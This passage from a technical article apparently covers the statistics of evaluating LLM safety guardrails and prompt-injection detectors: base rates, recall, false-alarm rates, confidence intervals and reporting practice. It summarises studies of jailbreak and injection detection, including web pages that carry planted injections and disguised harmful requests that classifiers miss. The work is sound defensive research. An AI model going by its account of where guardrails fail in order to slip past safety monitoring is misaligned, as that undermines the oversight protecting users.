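The researchers also tried different cutoffs, which changes the base rate and the make-up of both classes at once. Qwen Guard's verdicts stay the same throughout, with about 53,000 samples flagged:

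| Cutoff | Base rate | Qwen Guard recall | Qwen Guard FPR (calculated) | Qwen Guard precision | Qwen Guard F1 | ShieldGemma F1 | Flag-everything F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 25% | 96.5% | 0.819 | 0.495 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 46% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 58% | 33.8% | 0.494 | 0.545 | 0.392 |

As the cutoff rises, moderately toxic text moves from the harmful class to the harmless one. Qwen Guard flags this text more often than mild text and less often than extreme text, so its recall and FPR both rise. Harsh and colleagues report that the rankings are stable, and Qwen Guard stays first by recall, but by F1 it drops from first of the 14 at the lowest cutoff to tenth at the highest. At the lowest cutoff, flagging everything gives a higher F1 than any of the 14 achieves.

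### What does a missed attack cost?

Harsh and colleagues rank guardrails by recall because they consider missing harmful content a greater risk than flagging harmless content. In their view, a guardrail that misses three quarters of the harmful samples, as GPT-OSS Safeguard does here, is inadequate however precise it is. That's a reasonable judgment for many applications. But ranking by recall alone ignores false alarms, which still do some harm even if misses do more, so the ranking should include them with a smaller weight.

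The usual way to include both is expected cost per prompt:

Expected cost = π × (1 − R) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm)

Qwen Guard catches 6.7 points more of the harmful samples than Nemotron Safety but flags 14.9 points more of the harmless ones. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm:

| Base rate | Qwen Guard is cheaper than Nemotron if a miss costs more than | Flagging everything is cheaper than Qwen Guard if a miss costs more than |
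|---|---|---|
| 54.7% (the benchmark) | 1.8 false alarms | 2.8 false alarms |
| 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 1% | 220 | 330 |
| 0.1% | 2,200 | 3,400 |

At the benchmark's base rate, Qwen Guard is the best option only if a miss is between 1.8 and 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad should block everything, which is absurd for a chatbot. The problem is the base rate, not the value judgment. At a base rate of 1%, the same person should prefer no guardrail to any of the 14, because even ShieldGemma, the best of them in this case, is worth using only if a miss is at least 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The FPRs come from borderline text, so the guardrails would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

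The base rate also affects how a single guardrail's settings compare. Qwen Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues count controversial as unsafe. Counting it as safe would reduce recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and raise precision from 68.8% to 89.1%, which implies an FPR of about 7%. On the benchmark, counting controversial as unsafe catches roughly 16,000 more harmful samples and raises 14,000 more false alarms, which looks like a good trade. At a base rate of 1%, it would raise about 104 more false alarms for each extra harmful sample it caught.

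The formula treats every miss as equally bad, although a missed insult and a missed request for weapons instructions are not comparable, so a tester may need a separate weight for each category. It also leaves out any effect that false alarms have on recall when people review the flags. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms which suggest that operators stop trusting a device when half of its alarms are false, and a reviewer who ignores alarms will miss real attacks that the software flagged.

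### When flagging everything wins on F1

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports results for a rule that flags every prompt as malicious. The test with withheld attack types has 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts, a base rate of 66%. On this test, the rule has an F1 of 79.5%, higher than the 77.9% of the study's trained classifier. The paper explains that the classifier misses many attacks of the withheld types but keeps its FPR low.

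Averaged over three training runs, the classifier caught 533 attacks and flagged 24 harmless prompts, for a recall of 65.7% and an FPR of 5.7%. Setting its F1 equal to 2π / (1 + π) and solving for π shows that a guardrail beats the flag-everything rule on F1 only when:

π < (R − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

For this classifier the limit is 63.6%, slightly below the test's 66%. Removing about 80 attacks at random would have reversed the result. The last column below restates F1 for a base rate of 10%:

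| Rule or classifier | Recall | FPR | F1 at 66% (the test) | F1 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 79.5% | 18.2% |
| Deepset | 100% | 79.4% | 83.0% | 21.9% |
| Trained classifier | 65.7% | 5.7% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 91.6% | 2.6% | 95.0% | 85.1% |

Deepset flags 332 of the 418 harmless prompts and still has a higher F1 than the trained classifier on the test set. At a 10% base rate, it is barely better than flagging everything. A high base rate reduces how much false alarms lower F1, but it doesn't always put the wrong model first, since ProtectAI v2 has the best F1 at both base rates.

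### Restating a result for another base rate

A reader who has recall and FPR can calculate the other metrics for any base rate. Precision comes from Bayes' rule, and the formulas for F1 and accuracy are:

F1 = 2πR / (π × (1 + R) + (1 − π) × FPR)

Accuracy = π × R + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

If a paper gives precision P instead of the FPR, the reader can work backward from the test set's own base rate π₀:

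FPR = R × π₀ / (1 − π₀) × (1 − P) / P

The formula doesn't work on a recall-only slice, where π₀ is 1, because it divides by zero. Rounding also matters when precision is close to 1. Gate's published precision of 99.6% could be anything from 99.55% to 99.65%, which corresponds to an FPR between about 0.9% and 1.2%.

At a base rate of 1%, Gate's F1 falls from 97.4% to about 65%, and at 0.1% to about 16%. The precision of the trained classifier in the DeBERTa study drops from 95.7% on its test set to about 10% at a base rate of 1%. That 10% is uncertain, because 24 false alarms among 418 harmless prompts are compatible with an FPR from about 4% to 8%, which puts the precision between roughly 7% and 15%. Few services know their base rate, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

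### What is known about live traffic?

Benign prompts often dominate real traffic, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* notes, but published measurements are scarce. Most of the available figures are flag rates, the share of all traffic that a guardrail flags:

Flag rate = π × R + (1 − π) × FPR

A flag rate combines correct flags with false alarms, so it gives neither the base rate nor the FPR. It does set an upper limit on each kind of flag as a share of all examples.

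The AI company Anthropic has published several such figures for its LLM, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes jailbreak guardrails that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer system in the background on production traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Their classifiers target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the rate doesn't measure other kinds of misuse.

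Cunningham and colleagues present the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as a large improvement, but the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. In their comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, while two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final system. The main evidence that the final system is better is that it uses less computing power and that people paid to attack it found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

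A refusal rate measured on a public dataset can differ from the rate in live use. In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the older design and the first intermediate one would each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively.

A flag rate of 0.05% means the FPR can't be much above 0.05%, about a twentieth of Gate's FPR on its benchmark. But precision could still be low. If one query in 10,000 were an attempt to get weapons information and the system caught 90% of these attempts, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

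Other figures have the same limitation. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that restrictions on using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier LLMs would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that, in the company's tests, cut biology-related "fallbacks", which switch the user to a less capable model, by about 85%. If the update lost no correct detections, at most 15% of the earlier fallbacks can have been correct. If it lost some, the earlier precision could have been higher. We can't tell from the 85% figure which happened.

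A system that only selects conversations for further review can tolerate a higher FPR than one that blocks them. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it responds and assign a priority score for human review. At an FPR of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 0.1% of conversations were potentially harmful, about 7% of the flags would be correct. That would be intolerable if each flag blocked a user, but it may be acceptable for a preliminary filter that takes little compute.

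At least one study has measured a base rate for prompt injection, though for web pages rather than prompts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. The true rate is probably higher because a phrase search misses injections with unusual wording.

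Their search also confirms Axelsson's argument with real data. It matched 20,350 pages, and fewer than half contained a real injection, even though the search wrongly matched only about nine pages in a million. The false alarms included tutorials and news articles about such attacks. If a guardrail with Gate's recall and FPR scanned all the pages searched, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every injection it caught.

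An LLM that browses the web for a user doesn't visit pages at random, so its base rate could be far from one in 124,000. The confirmed pages belong to only 285 hosts, and someone who regularly uses one of those sites would encounter injections much more often. An attacker can also email an injection to a chosen target.

A company can measure precision by having people check a random sample of its flags. OpenAI's (2026) model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse separates offline from online evaluation and includes a section on understanding precision online. Measuring the base rate is harder because it also requires checking unflagged traffic for missed attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain only about ten attacks.

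## What must a report state so that its claim can be checked?

Recall and FPR are each one count divided by another, and a report must state both counts. Without them, readers can't tell how far a published rate might be from the rate on other prompts of the same kind.

### Sampling error in one slice

The 3/n limit in the previous section, known as the rule of three, is an approximation. If a guardrail's true FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms on n harmless prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f for which this chance is at least 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3.

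A guardrail that flags none of 50 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate (FPR) as high as 5.8% on similar text, at 95% confidence. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. A guardrail with a true FPR of 0.05% has a 78% chance of failing that test by flagging at least one prompt. If it flags exactly one, the tester needs about 4,750 prompts in total to support the same claim.

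The Wilson interval works for any observed rate p. It contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. Its 95% limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The more familiar formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Miller (2024) recommends it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for language model tests with many questions. When p is 0, though, the interval has no width, so a report of zero false alarms in 50 prompts would show no uncertainty about the true rate.

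Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual CLT-based 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did poorly on small tests, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

Addagada (2026), in *Semalith v1.4*, follows this advice for a small guardrail. The paper gives Wilson intervals for 22 results and marks the two slices with fewer than 100 prompts as "directional only". Its headline result is zero false alarms on 208 harmless prompts from AgentHarm, a benchmark for LLM agents, with an interval of 0% to 1.8%. (The rule of three gives 1.4% because it is a one-sided limit.)

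Another passage in the paper gives 0.1% to 2.7% for the same result. That can't be right, because the lower limit is above zero only if the guardrail raised at least one false alarm. One false alarm in 208 prompts gives exactly these limits. The previous version of Semalith had an FPR of 0.5%, or one in 208, so the second interval is probably left over from that version. A reader can work this out only because the paper gives the number of prompts.

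F1 needs a different interval because it isn't a share of all the prompts in a slice. Only prompts that are harmful or flagged affect it. The share of those that are both is J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), and F1 = 2J / (1 + J), so a tester can calculate Wilson limits for J and convert them to limits for F1.

Addagada reports an F1 of 53.8% with a margin of ±1.4 points, calculated by putting F1 directly into the Wilson formula with all 4,793 ToxicChat prompts. But F1 leaves out prompts that were neither toxic nor flagged. If about 7% of these prompts are toxic, as in the full dataset, at most about 910 were toxic or flagged, and the margin should be at least ±3.3 points.

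Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for F1 that in effect adds one example to each cell of the confusion matrix. The interval suits slices that contain both classes, but on an attack-only slice it would add a false positive even though there are no benign examples to misclassify.

### Prompts that are not independent

All these intervals assume independent prompts, but many attack sets contain several versions of each prompt. Oblakov and colleagues tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 2,756 disguised harmful requests, made by disguising about 345 requests in eight ways each. It missed 354, for a recall of 87.2%. The margin would be ±1.2 points if the results for the eight versions were independent, but ±3.5 points if they always succeeded or failed together, because the effective sample size would then be only about 345.

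When the results for different versions are partly correlated, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this increase from the data. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a set of math questions translated into several languages, and tripled it on a reading test. Miller also suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

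*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much scores vary when test questions are related. Scores on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Resampling whole sources did not fully account for this variation, and with ten templates the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In a test of 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, the intervals never contained it, because there was only one source to resample.

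Attack lists can have the same structure as these capability tests. The 500 classical Chinese jailbreaks from the Sangfor paper all came from one procedure, so they can give a precise estimate of the guardrail's recall against that procedure, but only one example of how it handles unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Sampling error in an average

With k independent slices, the variance of a macro average is:

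Variance = (1/k²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

Every slice has the same weight in the average, but a small nᵢ makes that slice's term in the variance large. Semalith's results include recall on 15 slices, with 21,481 attacks in total. The unweighted mean recall is 85.8%, with a margin of about ±1 point. The three smallest slices contain only 244 attacks, 1.1% of the total, but account for 81% of the variance. A few hundred more prompts in the small slices would therefore improve the average's precision far more than another 10,000 in the large ones.

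The bootstrap can give intervals for averages and other complicated metrics. Goehausen and Sousa resample each class separately within each dataset, repeat this 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. More repetitions would make the limits more reproducible but wouldn't narrow the interval.

The method has two weaknesses for single-class slices. If a slice has no false alarms, neither does any resample, so its FPR seems to have no uncertainty. Every resample also uses the same 16 datasets, so the interval doesn't cover how the guardrail might perform on a new dataset.

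For recall and FPR, a tester can avoid the first problem by combining the slices' Wilson limits. If slice i has weight wᵢ, rate pᵢ and upper limit uᵢ, the upper limit of the average is:

Average + √(Σ wᵢ²(uᵢ − pᵢ)²)

The lower limit uses the distances to the lower Wilson limits in the same way.

### Comparing two guardrails

When two guardrails judge the same prompts, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose A catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and B catches 880. If the counts are treated as coming from separate samples, the two-point difference has a margin of ±2.7 points, so it could be due to chance. McNemar's test, which is paired, uses only the attacks that exactly one guardrail caught. If the two are equally good, each such attack is equally likely to favor either one.

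| | Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails that usually agree | 25 | 5 | 0.03% |
| Guardrails that often disagree | 100 | 80 | 16% |

Both rows are compatible with totals of 900 and 880, so a reader can't run the test from the totals alone. Researchers should therefore publish either the verdict on each prompt or these two counts.

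The gain comes from the fact that guardrails tend to find the same prompts difficult. According to Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable scores halves the variance of their difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which appears to be an arithmetic error.)

In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) compared the same 2,049 test prompts written in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a mixture of languages. With a paired bootstrap, they distinguished a 2.4-point drop in one LLM's macro-F1 from chance. Two separate samples of that size would probably have been too small to show this.

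Researchers who don't have a competitor's individual verdicts have to compare published scores, and they can easily understate the error. Goehausen and Sousa's comparison of Gate with Lakera Guard on ILION-Bench is an example. Lakera Guard's published F1 of 80.9% came from 380 prompts, so they drew samples of 380 from Gate's 400 results. This gave Gate an F1 of 84.5%, with an interval of 83.7% to 85.4%.

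The interval is so narrow that they must have sampled without replacement, leaving out only 20 prompts each time. Gate's actual margin of error is at least about ±3 points, and Lakera Guard's is similar. So the 3.6-point gap could be chance, although a paired test might still show it is real.

The totals are occasionally enough for a paired test. Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of the 208 AgentHarm prompts (6.3%), and Semalith flagged none, so all 13 disagreements favor Semalith. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 0.02% of the time. Addagada doesn't report this test, but its result supports the paper's claim that Semalith raises fewer false alarms on this slice.

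A significant result on an attack-only slice gives no information about false alarms. Addagada found that PromptGuard 2 significantly beat the previous version of Semalith on several attack-only slices, but it flagged 98% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. That figure is suspicious, because Fomin measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for PromptGuard 2 on his harmless datasets. The difference is so large that Addagada or Fomin may have misread the model's output.

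Testing many slices also produces some false findings. With 22 independent slices, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is 68%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for comparing language models, re-analyzes a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What published reports leave out

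Goehausen and Sousa collected published results for competing detectors on their datasets and found that researchers reported FPR least often and F1 and recall most often. This is partly because attack-only datasets have no FPR to report. On a mixed slice with P harmful prompts, a reader who has recall (R) and F1 can calculate the number of false alarms as P × (2R/F1 − 1 − R).

To check the interval around an FPR, a reader needs the number of harmless prompts, not just the total. Semalith's results table lists 1,234 prompts beside its FPR on BeaverTails, but the interval matches the 532 harmless ones. A reader who used the listed total would wrongly conclude that the interval was incorrect.

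Another frequent gap is how the researchers scored outputs that contained no usable verdict. Oblakov and colleagues grade each guardrail only on the prompts for which it gave one, while Kabir and colleagues count four unreadable outputs from one LLM as errors. Suppose a guardrail receives 1,000 attacks, gives no verdict on 50 and catches 855 of the rest:

| Treatment of the 50 missing verdicts | Recall |
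|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.0% |
| Count them as not flagged | 85.5% |
| Count them as flagged | 90.5% |

The best choice is to score a missing verdict as whatever the application would do without one. Counting every missing verdict as an error doesn't correspond to any real system, because it assumes that the application allows the prompt if it is an attack and blocks it if it is harmless.

A report must also state training overlap as a share of the test prompts. Addagada reports 0.22% for the AgentHarm slice, which is 169 matches divided by the 76,204 training examples. If each match involved a different one of the 208 test prompts, 81% of the test prompts would also appear in the training data, which would greatly weaken the headline claim of zero false alarms.

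A large overlap with training data doesn't always explain a good result. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed four of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, and at least 27.1% of that set overlaps its training data. Even if all four misses were among the prompts outside this known overlap, recall on those prompts would be 99.9%. But the true overlap may be higher, and the same guardrail caught only 88% of the English versions of these attacks.

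Existing reporting standards cover part of what a report must state. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets minimum criteria for studies of AI diagnostic tests in medicine. It requires at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, which a guardrail paper could satisfy with recall alone. It also requires studies to state the test's intended use and its place in the workflow. This requirement would be more valuable for guardrails, because the intended use determines which harmless text the guardrail will receive.

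*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It requires a measure of uncertainty, including the confidence level of any interval, and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about baselines and about how the overall result relates to the results for subgroups. Both would help a reader notice that a rule that flags everything beats a published F1.

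Official guidance focuses on testing the LLMs themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft about automated benchmarks for language models. One of the draft's three sections is on analyzing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover how to present a guardrail's results on a single-class slice.

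### A model report

The following results are for an invented guardrail that protects a company's customer-service chatbot:

| Slice | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall (95% interval) | FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 900 of 1,000 | None in slice | 90.0% (88.0–91.7%) | Not defined |
| Email injections | 42 of 60 | None in slice | 70.0% (57.5–80.1%) | Not defined |
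| Public chat data | 160 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 80.0% (73.9–85.0%) | 2.0% (1.2–3.2%) |
| Customer questions | None in slice | 6 of 3,000 | Not defined | 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | None in slice | 0 of 50 | Not defined | 0.0% (0.0–7.1%) |
| Pooled average | 1,102 of 1,260 | 22 of 3,850 | 87.5% (85.5–89.1%) | 0.6% (0.4–0.9%) |
| Macro average | 3 slices | 3 slices | 80.0% (75.3–83.8%) | 0.7% (0.5–3.1%) |

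The macro FPR could be as high as 3.1%, mainly because the last slice has only 50 prompts. A bootstrap would have missed this uncertainty because that slice has no false alarms. Similarly, the email slice accounts for 80% of the variance in macro recall.

The report also needs the conditions behind these numbers:

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.62 for every slice, the lowest value that flagged at most 0.2% of 5,000 other customer questions |
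| Assumed base rate | 0.1%. With the macro recall and the FPR on customer questions, precision is 29% (16–47% over the range of that FPR) |
| Missing verdicts | 9 attacks and 3 harmless prompts, counted as not flagged because the chatbot would answer them |
| Training overlap | 31 of the 1,000 jailbreaks. Recall on the other 969 is 89.7% |
| Related prompts | None known, so the intervals treat all prompts as independent |

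### If readers need a single number

A buyer can't easily rank ten guardrails from two tables each, so it is reasonable to want one number per guardrail. Which number is defensible depends on the decision the buyer is making.

The best metric for choosing a guardrail for a particular service is recall at a false positive rate fixed on that service's own harmless traffic. Every guardrail then produces false alarms at the same rate, so the ranking depends only on the share of attacks each one catches. If nobody knows the likely mix of attacks, macro recall is the best choice, but it still needs a confidence interval.

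An operator who can estimate the base rate and the relative harm of each type of error can use expected loss instead. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms. Without a guardrail, the expected loss is equivalent to 0.10 false alarms per prompt. With the invented guardrail, it falls to about 0.022, based on the guardrail's macro recall and its FPR on customer questions.

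A security team that expects attackers to look for weak points should use the lowest recall on any relevant slice, with every slice measured at the same threshold. Here the lowest recall is 70%, on email injections. Its interval is wide, which is a good reason to collect more than 60 email injections.
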